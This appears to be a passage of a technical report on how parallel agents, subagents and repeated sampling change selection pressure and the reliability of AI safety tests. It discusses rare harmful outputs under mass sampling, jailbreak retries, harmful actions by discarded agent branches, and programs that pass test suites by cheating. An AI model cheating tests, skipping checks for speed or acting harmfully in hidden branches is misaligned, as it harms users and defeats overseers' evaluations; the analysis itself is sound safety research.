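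TreeFlex limits the active context to 32,768 tokens, but the whole search can use many more because each segment starts from a restored state. The model also receives summaries of what happened in other branches, so its later attempts are not independent samples. Counting the branches would show how much the agent explored but would not be enough to calculate the selection pressure.

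## Parallel branches and subagents behind one answer

With best-of-n, voting and most forms of tree search, a developer sets or at least limits the number of chains. In some commercial products, the provider or the model now sets the number instead. A user sends one request and receives one answer, but the number of chains behind that answer can vary between requests.

### Parallel computation as a product feature

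OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. This could mean best-of-n, voting or merging, so we can't tell how strongly the system selects. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about the Pro version, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could matter.

GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has a setting named "ultra" that runs four agents in parallel by default, according to the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Each agent is a copy of the model with its own context. According to OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), a root agent hands out tasks to subagents, which work on them at the same time and report back. The root agent then combines the results into the final answer. OpenAI trained the model to work this way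 and by default lets it decide when to create subagents and how many.

| Test | One agent | Four agents | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp, searches for obscure facts | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro, proof-of-concept attacks on complex software | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

The gains are modest. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has only 89 tasks, so 3.1 points is about three tasks. OpenAI also ran BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro with 16 agents and reports that adding agents gave better results in less time on all three tests.

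A difference of a few percentage points can matter when companies compare models. The main text of the announcement reports 92.2% on BrowseComp for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, but the table gives that score for four agents and 90.4% for one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% for a newer model, introduced in September 2026, and also lists 90.4% for Sol. On this test, running four agents raised the score by 1.8 points, more than the 1.1 points gained by moving to the next generation.

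For ultra, OpenAI's charts show the root agent's elapsed time but count the output tokens and cost of all agents. This makes sense because users wait for the root agent's answer and pay for every token. But it makes elapsed time as poor a guide to total computation as the length of the longest chain.

xAI offers a similar mode with its Grok 4.20 model. xAI states that one request launches several agents, which discuss the question, and that a leader agent writes the answer. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, lists 4 and 16 as the possible numbers of agents. APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, sent a beta version a prompt of about 40 tokens and got a bill for 39,263 input tokens and 9,997 output tokens. That is one measurement by one reseller, but it illustrates how little the visible prompt may reveal about the work behind an answer.

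In 2025, Google introduced a Deep Think mode for Gemini that works on several ideas at once, and Anthropic introduced a research feature for Claude that uses subagents to look into different parts of a question in parallel.

### Dividing a task and repeating it

Four agents can split a job or each do all of it. If they split it, every agent's work goes into the result, and the system doesn't choose among candidates. If each does the whole job and the root agent keeps one result, the system is running best-of-4 with the root agent as the scorer. The n in the best-of-n formula counts candidates for the same part of the answer, so it is 1 when the agents split the job and 4 when each does all of it.

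Systems can also mix the two. Suppose a document has 16 parts of 1,000 tokens each, and a system has 16 agents to write it.

| Arrangement | Longest chain | Total tokens | KL at most, in nats | Largest increase in an output's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent writes one part | 1,000 | 16,000 | 0 | None |
| Two agents compete for each eighth of the document | 2,000 | 32,000 | 1.5 | 256 times |
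| Four agents compete for each quarter | 4,000 | 64,000 | 2.5 | 256 times |
| All 16 agents write the whole document | 16,000 | 256,000 | 1.8 | 16 times |

These figures exclude what the root agent writes. They compare each arrangement with one in which each of the same assignments goes to a single agent, and they assume that the agents work independently. Under these assumptions, each competition adds its own best-of-n term, as each step does in tree search. For four competitions among four agents, the limit is 4 × (log 4 − 3/4), or 2.5 nats.

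When agents compete to write each quarter of a draft, the system can combine the best version of each quarter. It can therefore select more strongly than by choosing among 16 complete drafts, with one-fourth of the tokens. Every row has the same number of agents, but the arrangement that uses the most tokens does not select the most strongly.

Dividing a job can still change the quality of the typical output, even when nothing chooses among several outputs. OpenAI lists focused context as an advantage of subagents, since material about one part of a job can interfere with work on another. But division can make the result worse if the parts have to fit together closely.

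Imagining the loss of an agent's output helps show whether the agent did part of a divided task or was a rival to other agents. Losing part of a divided task would leave a gap in the answer, while losing a rival's output would leave the answer complete but give the root agent fewer options.

Some cases fall between dividing up work and choosing among competing answers. Suppose a website has gone down, and three subagents look at the database, the network and the latest code change. Each answers a different question, and the root agent needs all three reports to rule causes out. One agent could check the same three causes in turn, so this is mostly division of work. But if each subagent returns a complete diagnosis and the root agent accepts the most convincing one, the root agent is choosing among competing answers. It scores them imperfectly, so it may accept a diagnosis that is confidently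 worded but wrong.

*GPT-6 Astra* also includes an example of simply repeating the task. On SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks with one attempt each and 99.2% with up to four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the rates for up to four attempts assume a perfect scorer. A system that had to choose among the attempts without the answer key could do no better and would probably do worse.

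The numbers for Sol also show that repeated attempts help little on some tasks. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task, four independent attempts would solve about 96% of them. The actual figure is 68.7%, which means that Sol almost always fails on many of the tasks. On those tasks there is usually no successful attempt to choose, and on tasks that Sol always solves, any choice succeeds.

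### Models that learn to branch and merge

In the products described so far, agents are separate copies of a model that exchange messages. Researchers have also trained models to branch in the middle of a single reasoning process. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) describes such a model as having two actions besides writing text:

- *Spawn* starts one or more child threads, which cannot read each other's text.
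- *Join* combines the children's outputs, for example by placing them one after another or summarizing them, and returns the result to the parent, which continues writing.

*Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025) trains this behavior in three stages. Reinforcement learning first teaches the model to write in a parallel format without outside examples. Fine-tuning on the model's own outputs then makes the format stable, and a second round of reinforcement learning improves the parallel reasoning. The model can write two steps at the same time if neither depends on the other.

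Suppose a parent thread writes 2,000 tokens, spawns four child threads that write 3,000 tokens each, and writes another 1,000 tokens after joining them. The model generates 15,000 tokens in total, but the longest sequence from start to finish is 6,000. A token limit on each thread would still allow the parent to spawn forty children instead of four.

The threads may divide the work or compete. *ThreadWeaver* mentions that a model can work through independent sub-cases of a problem, try alternative solution paths and check partial results in parallel. Threads divide the work in a proof by cases, where every case is needed, and compete when they try alternative paths, since only one has to work. If the parent receives all the outputs and then uses one, it selects that one during its later reasoning, without a separate scoring step that software could log.

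Learned branching also makes the baseline for selection pressure harder to define. A single try by such a model already includes the branches and any choice the parent makes among them, so the KL divergence between the model's output and a single try is zero. *BOND* has the same problem, because training moved the effect of best-of-n into the model. A researcher could instead compare the model with a version that cannot branch, but the difference would also include the benefits of dividing the work.

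### Extra branches without rivals

*Second Thought* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that adds parallel reasoning with almost no competition between branches. An agent that uses tools normally stops reasoning while it waits for a tool to return a result. During this wait, the software starts four branches from the agent's current state. One checks the assumptions behind the current plan, one recalls earlier information, one prepares for likely results, and one suggests other strategies. When the result arrives, the software stops the branches and adds their finished notes to what the agent reads next.

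The software keeps up to five notes from each branch, with no vote or ranking. The branch that suggests other strategies gives the main agent options, but these are notes of up to 25 words, not competing solutions.

The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 150 software repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. In the second row, Sun and colleagues made the main chain keep reasoning for at least as long as the branches would have. In the last row, the main chain waited for the branches to finish, so their text also counts as part of the main chain's sequence.

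| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens in sequence | Tokens in parallel branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.7% | 23,800 | None |
| Longer reasoning in the main chain | 49.3% | 54,500 | None |
| Four branches while tools run | 52.0% | 20,300 | 13,600 |
| Four branches, main chain waits | 56.7% | Up to 48,400 | Counted in sequence |

When the agent ran parallel branches during tool calls, its main chain became 15% shorter, but the total number of generated tokens rose by about 42%. Someone who measured only the main chain would conclude that the agent had reasoned less.

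The 3.3-point gain over the ordinary agent, a difference of five tasks, is not statistically significant. Two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark showed significant gains, of 10.2 and 12.4 points, both on Terminal-Bench 2.1. So this kind of extra work can improve an agent considerably on some tasks with almost no selection among complete candidates. It also raised the cost per task on SWE-Bench Pro by 66% to 182%, mainly because each branch has to read the agent's history.

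### Branches that share their findings

Parallel chains often rediscover the same facts. *Share More, Search Less* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets chains working on the same problem exchange findings before they finish. Every 2,048 tokens, the software pauses the chains and has the model extract short findings from each, such as an intermediate result or a counterexample. It removes near-duplicates and puts the rest into a common pool. The software shows the pool to every chain only once new findings become rarer.

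A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model running 64 chains generated about 1.5 million tokens per problem on the 2024 and 2025 HMMT competitions, though no chain could exceed about 38,000 tokens. The timing of the exchange considerably affected how often individual chains were right.

| When sharing begins | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| When new findings fall below 40% of their initial rate | 58.4% | 66.8% |
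| When new findings fall below 30% of their initial rate | 53.9% | 59.7% |

The researchers suggest that early sharing makes the chains settle on the same approach too soon. Sharing late leaves less time to benefit from the pool.

Chains that share findings are not independent samples from the original prompt, so the n-fold limit for best-of-n does not apply to them. If a wrong result enters the pool, all 64 chains may read it and give the same wrong answer in the vote.

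The paper includes a simple model of how much correlated chains are worth. Each chain gives a noisy estimate of the answer, and the errors of any two chains have a correlation of ρ. K chains then provide as much information as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent chains. With a correlation of 0.1, 64 chains are worth about nine, and no number of chains is worth more than ten. Errors can be correlated even if the chains never communicate, since they come from the same model.

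A similar calculation applies to selection when chains share part of their text. Suppose half the variance in their scores comes from a shared beginning, which varies from run to run, and half from what each chain writes afterwards. The beginning raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which chain wins. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 chains averages 1.66 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.34 if the chains were independent. That is about the same as the best of 13 independent chains. The number of agents can therefore overstate the amount of selection, even when they all compete with each other.

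### What developers can limit and see

OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes how developers can use subagents in their own software. In July 2026, the feature covered only the GPT-5.6 models. The current page adds GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with the same defaults. A root agent can create subagents, send them messages, give them more work, wait for them or interrupt them. Subagents can also create their own subagents.

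The main numerical setting limits how many subagents can be active at once. The default is three, or four agents counting the root, as in ultra. Developers can raise this limit, and OpenAI sets no fixed maximum for it, for the total number of subagents in a run, or for the depth of the tree. Because a new subagent can start when another finishes, a run could use 300 subagents that write 8,000 tokens each, or 2.4 million tokens in total, with no more than three active at once.

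Developers also cannot use the setting that caps the number of tool calls or request summaries of the model's reasoning in this mode. The system automatically compresses each agent's older context, so an agent can continue after its conversation grows too long for the model to read in full.

Developers can still count the agents, because the output records each new subagent and labels every item with the agent it belongs to. They can also see calls to the tools that their own software runs. But OpenAI encrypts the messages between agents, and in its example of a new subagent, only the name is readable, not the assignment. A developer would have to infer whether two subagents received the same task from their names, their tool calls and any text they output. Two agents that read different folders are probably dividing the work, while two that write different fixes for the same bug are probably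 making competing attempts at the same task. The user may see none of this, because an application can choose to display only the root agent's final answer, as some of OpenAI's sample programs do.

Developers can reduce the uncertainty by assigning the tasks themselves. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt assigns one agent to review a code change for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. The root agent then removes duplicates and resolves conflicts. The roles make this a division of labor, although the root agent may still choose between contradictory findings. OpenAI's list of suitable uses includes both divided work, such as exploring separate parts of a large codebase, and trying separate approaches to one problem.

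Time and token use can also help show whether agents divide a job or each do all of it. If four agents divide a job evenly, they finish sooner and together generate about as many tokens as one agent would, plus some for coordination. If all four do the whole job and the root agent compares the results, they generate about four times as many tokens and finish no sooner. OpenAI reports that ultra uses more tokens and gives better results in less time. The shorter time suggests that the agents divide at least some of the work.

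Agents competing on the same task can also save time if the root agent stops at the first success. Suppose an agent needs between 10 and 60 minutes to find an obscure fact, with every time in that range equally likely. On average, one agent takes 35 minutes, while the fastest of four independent agents takes 20. This is best-of-4 with speed as the scorer, so it favors whatever makes an attempt fast, which may include skipping checks.

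## Rare behaviours and safety tests run one sample at a time

Most safety tests ask a model each question once or a few times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests can miss harmful answers that the model gives only rarely. A system that draws many candidates per question is much more likely to generate one of these answers. Whether that answer reaches the user depends on how the scorer ranks it.

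If a behavior occurs in a single try with probability p, the probability that at least one of n independent candidates shows it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 tries has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 candidates. The table shows how often best-of-n returns that behavior with four different scorers.

| Candidates (n) | Scorer ranks it first | Score is unrelated to it | Scorer ranks it just below the top 1% | Scorer ranks it last |
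|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 64 | 0.64% | 0.01% | 0.34% | Almost never |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% | 0.0004% | Almost never |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | Almost never | Almost never |

Drawing more candidates can therefore make a system more dangerous, safer or neither. A program that cheats on the tests may pass every test in a suite, while a reward model trained to prefer refusals will probably rank a harmful answer low. With the scorer in the fourth column, the behavior is most common at around 100 candidates, so tests with 1 candidate or with 1,000 would miss the peak. Beyond 100, the candidates almost always include an answer that the scorer ranks higher than the one showing the behavior.

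A clean test result also rules out less than it seems to. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 questions once each and finds no harmful answers. If the true rate were 0.3%, the test would still find none about 5% of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a system that picks the best of 64 candidates could return harmful answers up to 17.5% of the time.

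To get the same 0.3% assurance for the best-of-64 system, the developer would need about 64,000 clean single answers. Running the whole system on 1,000 questions takes as many chains and includes the scorer, so it measures what users would receive.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five small open models. They used no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

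| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each gives one answer, but not after 10,000.

Not all of the increase comes from the number of samples. Greedy decoding follows the most likely token at each step, so a model that complies with a request 30% of the time may still refuse it in its greedy answer. The judge also makes mistakes, which accumulate across samples just as harmful answers do. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is usually more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

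Small changes in wording can matter more than thousands of extra samples. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the most harmful rephrasing. This is a particular problem when a root agent writes the assignments for its subagents, because a test of the user's original prompt may be a poor guide to how a subagent will respond to the root agent's version.

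Sampling 10,000 answers per prompt takes too much compute for routine testing, so the paper proposes *importance sampling*. The researchers alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and give each harmful answer a weight of

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

A harmful answer that the unsafe version writes 1,000 times as often as the original model counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, and a harmless answer counts as zero. The average of these values estimates the original model's harmful rate. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only in single-turn conversations with models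 that have no separate reasoning stage.

### The same average rate, different risks

An average over many prompts can't show how much the risk grows with repeated sampling. The table compares three models that all give harmful answers to 1% of prompts in a single try. It shows the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer among n samples.

| Samples per prompt (n) | Every prompt has a 1% rate | Rates vary widely | 1% of prompts always fail, the rest never |
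|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 64 | 47% | 19% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

In the middle column, the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, so the rate is close to zero for most prompts and high for a few. A test with one sample per prompt gives the same result for all three models. Even a few dozen samples per prompt would help tell them apart.

Some evidence that real models resemble the middle column comes from work on capabilities. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many problems a model solves in at least one of many independent attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. If the model had a 15.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved practically all of them in 250 attempts.

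Success on the first attempt sometimes predicted success over many attempts very poorly. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a sample of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On a set of programming contest problems, Google's Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, but the Pythia models still solved none after 10,000 attempts. A tester who saw only the first attempts would have had trouble telling Gemma-2B from a model that never succeeds.

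Drawing more samples makes a rare answer more likely to appear, but the system must also select it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of MATH problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. Majority voting and reward models had to choose without knowing which answer was correct, and their largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Rare harmful answers would likewise stay rare in the final output if the scorer did not favor them. Proof checkers and test suites select rare successes, but a test suite will also select a rare program that passes by cheating.

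Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the shape of such curves. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1−p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But the share of problems in a set that remain unsolved often falls only as a power law, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. If b is 0.3, halving that share takes ten times as many attempts.

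The difference comes from problems with tiny success rates. Suppose the success rates in a set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing k times is then

∫ (1−p)^k dp = 1/(k+1)

After nine attempts, 10% of the problems remain unsolved on average, compared with 0.2% if every problem had a 50% success rate. The easy problems are solved quickly, and those with success rates near zero remain. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law with exponent b appears when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and that under mild conditions it appears only then.

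The same pattern appeared in data from repeated jailbreak attempts on Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models, using 159 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Repeated attempts succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, and no group of prompts had extremely low success rates, so attack success rose faster than a power law would predict.

A safety tester who wants to predict what happens at large n therefore needs to know how many prompts have rates just above zero, and a few samples can't show this. With 100 samples per prompt, a rate of one in 1,000 usually looks the same as zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the rates of all prompts together and use it to calculate the results for larger k. On synthetic data, this needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation than fitting the power law directly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language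 Models* (2025) shows that their fit can put too many prompts near zero. The paper instead fits a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts, and allocates samples unevenly between problems.

### Forecasting failures on prompts nobody has tested

A deployed system also receives far more prompts than any test contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how risky the worst of these prompts will be. For each test prompt, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer shows the behavior. They convert it to a score,

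ψ = −log(−log p)

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts.

Suppose the elicitation probability p is one in a million for the worst prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, p is about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could foresee a serious failure this way even if none occurred during testing.

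Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this with generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That share rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

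Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because software can compute that without sampling. The sentence was a proxy for the many ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and looked for a keyword anywhere in the text. The forecasts in that experiment were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

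The forecasts cover more prompts, with one answer to each. Jones and colleagues give the chance of at least one harmful answer across m prompts as

1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₘ)

If the system draws n candidates per prompt, the chance that all of them are harmless is the single-candidate chance raised to the power n. The chance that at least one harmful candidate appears therefore depends on the total number of samples, which can be far larger than the number of requests. If each candidate has a one-in-100-million chance of being harmful, a million requests with one sample each have a 1% chance of producing at least one harmful candidate. With 64 samples per request, the chance is 47%.

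The method did less well in a newer test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The method's forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They say forecasts may be too low because the scores rise faster than a straight line, or because users send a rare kind of prompt that the test set does not contain. If common prompts carry little information about the rare kind, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can correct the second problem. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model so that its worst cases follow the line. In an artificial task where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training also lowered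 the worst-case risk.

Angell and colleagues got good forecasts by combining the extreme-value approach with their importance-sampling estimates, but they predicted from 30% of a set of rephrased requests to the other 70%, which is little more than twice as many prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues extrapolated much further, but also within the same kind of prompt. The errors could be considerably larger in real deployments, where users change their requests in response to the model.

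### Actions of discarded branches

Unlike a discarded answer that nobody reads, an agent's discarded branch can cause harm, because it may already have deleted a file, sent an email or attacked a server. The scorer chooses too late to prevent these side effects, so the risk depends on every branch, not just the chosen one.

If each of 64 independent branches has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^64, or 6.2%. The table compares this with what a reviewer would find by reading only the delivered branch, or by reading all the parts when the agents split the job.

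| Arrangement | Runs with a harmful action | Runs in which the delivered work shows one |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 64 agents compete, and the scorer ignores the action | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| 64 agents compete, and the scorer ranks harmful branches last | 6.2% | Almost none |
| 64 agents each do a 64th of the job | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the second row, the delivered branch looks clean in about 98% of the runs with a harmful action. In the third row, a better scorer makes the delivered work look completely safe but prevents none of the harmful actions. Dividing the job among agents adds little risk in this example because we assume that risk is proportional to work, and the agents together do as much work as one agent would.

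Whether the branches fail independently affects how harmful actions are distributed across runs, but not their average number. If all 64 branches make the same mistake whenever one does, only 0.1% of runs contain a harmful action, but each of those runs contains 64. Either way, the system takes an average of 64 harmful actions per 1,000 runs, compared with one for a single agent.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate of a single response. According to the paper, models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in this number. To estimate side effects, a developer would also have to multiply by the number of branches per query, including discarded ones.

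These calculations apply only when branches can affect the outside world. If each branch runs in a sandbox and the system carries out only the winner's actions, the discarded branches do no damage. The risk then depends on the scorer, as it does for text. An agent that searches live websites or uses a company's real accounts doesn't have this protection.

### OpenAI's choices about what to test

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) relies mainly on tests of ordinary GPT-5.5 to assess the safety of GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with parallel compute. This is reasonable because, for common behaviors, the ordinary version's failure rate is probably close to Pro's. Pro may even fail less often if it selects answers with a scorer that penalizes harmful ones. Repeating every safety test with Pro would also take several times the compute, which OpenAI might better use to test more prompts.

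The argument is weaker for rare behaviors, because the result depends on the number of candidates and the scorer, and OpenAI has disclosed neither. Using prompts that represent real traffic, OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses could violate its harassment policy before other safeguards apply. If Pro picked the best of 16 candidates, its figure could range from almost zero to about 0.9%. OpenAI may well know that its scorer ranks such responses low, but readers of the card can't check this.

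OpenAI could investigate this without running Pro on every test. Testers could take the harmful answers they already have from earlier work, mix each one with ordinary answers to the same prompt, and record how often the scorer picks it. This would show directly whether selection makes known failures more or less common, and testers wouldn't have to wait for rare answers to turn up. It would not cover unknown failures, or systems that merge answers instead of choosing one.

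Running agents in parallel can make severe actions more common per request than in single-sample tests. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 continue recent internal coding sessions with simulated tools. A monitor rated 0.01% of the final turns at severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none at severity 4. If a scorer filters text before users see it, 0.01% might overestimate how often they see such output. But if 16 branches acted independently with real tools, each at that rate, about 0.16% of requests would involve a severity 3 action.

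Tests based on real traffic are useful because they estimate how often a failure will happen, not just whether it can, but they are weak at measuring very rare failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment loses resolution once events become rare enough. Searching for prompts that cause failures finds extreme cases but does not show how likely they are in normal use.

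When OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models that it added to ChatGPT in August 2026, it used the lowest reasoning setting for safety tests and the highest for capability tests. It chose the lowest for safety because most people use the models at that setting. That setting may also make the safety tests harder, since OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models follow safety policies. Capability tests are meant to find an upper bound, so a developer should give the model every advantage.

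The two sets of results describe different systems, though. The August release included a slider that lets paying users choose how much effort the model makes. The capability results show what an agent working at maximum effort could do, while the safety results show how a less thorough version behaves, so neither covers a dangerous mistake made at maximum effort. More reasoning might prevent the mistake, but a longer run also gives the agent more opportunities to act. Running a sample of the safety tests at maximum effort would show which effect is larger.

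A model's performance at maximum effort isn't necessarily an upper bound on its capability, because the setting limits only how long one agent reasons. A user can also run several agents or try the same task many times. OpenAI does account for repeated attempts at jailbreaks by reporting worst-case results for attackers with different budgets. It expects these results to vary more at high budgets because the model and the grader must both be robust in every scenario. These budgets reflect the attacker's persistence, not the number of candidates the system draws for each reply, which is a separate source of risk.

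### More compute than the model saw in training

In best-of-n, the rate of a behaviour in single answers limits its rate in the whole system, since choosing among n answers makes no output more than n times as likely. This limit does not hold when the model itself has learned to use more compute, for example by writing longer chains or coordinating more agents. Such a model could behave with 100 agents in ways quite unlike anything it does with one.

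Tillman argues that tests for dangerous capabilities become much harder with *compute extrapolation*, where models keep improving beyond the amount of compute they used per task in training. A model trained with chains of up to 100,000 tokens gains nothing from a million unless it has this ability. If it does, a test at 100,000 tokens would underestimate what a user with more compute could achieve.

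Tillman sets the boundary at the amount N for which 99% of training compute goes to tasks that each use N or less, so that one unusually large training task doesn't move it. He then describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope is the actual gain divided by the gain that the curve below N predicts. If that curve predicts a rise from 60% to 80% at ten times N and the model reaches 70%, the slope is 0.5.

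In his view, AI companies began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects high ceilings in fields where a model can easily recognize partial progress, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. Outsiders don't know how much compute a company used per task in training, so they can't tell where the boundary is or whether a test went beyond it.

Measurements in cybersecurity support part of Tillman's argument. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, though it cautions that other fields may differ. It also reports that newer models gain more from extra compute, so scores at a fixed budget increasingly understate what they can do. These results don't establish compute extrapolation in Tillman's sense, because that would require knowing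 how much compute the models used in training.

In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposes replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute, and updating companies' preparedness frameworks to reflect realistic high-compute use. If a curve were still rising at the largest tested budget, readers would at least know that the last score is not a ceiling. Safety testers could likewise plot the rate of harmful outputs or actions against the number of chains. These curves would be harder to measure than capability curves, because the most important failures may not occur at all within a tester's compute budget.

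## What token limits, sample limits and selection limits each count

A developer who wants to limit how hard a system optimizes has to decide what to count. The table shows five systems with a limit of 8,000 tokens per chain. Every finished chain uses all 8,000, and the table excludes any tokens the scorer writes.

| System | Longest chain | Total tokens | Selection pressure, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
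| One chain | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Majority vote over 64 chains | 8,000 | 512,000 | At most 0.9 |
| Best of 64 | 8,000 | 512,000 | At most 3.2 |
| Tree search, 8 options at each of 10 steps | 8,000 | 64,000 | At most 12.0 |
| Four agents dividing a task | 8,000 | 32,000 | 0 |

The selection figures come from the formulas in earlier sections. The figure for the vote assumes that the model gives its most common answer 40% of the time. The tree search keeps one of eight 800-token continuations at each step. The four agents do different parts of the job, so there are no alternative versions of any part to select from.

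A per-chain budget gives the same figure for all five systems, and making it stricter doesn't distinguish them. If the limit fell to 4,000 tokens, every system would use half the computation, but the selection figures would stay the same.

### Total tokens or computation

A limit on total tokens corrects the undercount of computation, because it includes all the text that the vote and best-of-64 generate, 64 times as much as the single chain. But the tree search uses only an eighth as many tokens as best-of-64 and can select almost four times as hard. A limit of 100,000 tokens per output would therefore allow the tree search but block best-of-64 and the vote, even though the vote hardly selects at all.

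A system can also sample more chains by making each one shorter. With 64,000 tokens, it can choose among 8 chains of 8,000 tokens, 64 chains of 1,000 or 640 chains of 100. The upper limits on selection are then 1.2, 3.2 and 5.5 nats, respectively. Using more, shorter chains makes most sense for tasks that need little reasoning.

People who count total tokens also have to agree on which ones to include. In the main experiment of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt at a task. The per-attempt figure includes input, so a document counts again each time the model rereads it, but excludes tokens used by the judge model that graded some answers. The per-call limit alone gives little idea of the size of these runs.

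Token counts also ignore the size of the model, although a large model needs more computation per token than a small one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies record their computing use in GPU-hours and convert different chips to a common unit. GPU-hours measure computation better than tokens do, but like total tokens, they do not distinguish drawing many candidates from writing one long answer.

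### Number of candidates

A limit of n candidates guarantees that best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is in a single try, whatever the scorer. If a developer allows at most 16 candidates, a failure that occurs in one of 10,000 single tries will reach users at most 16 times in 10,000.

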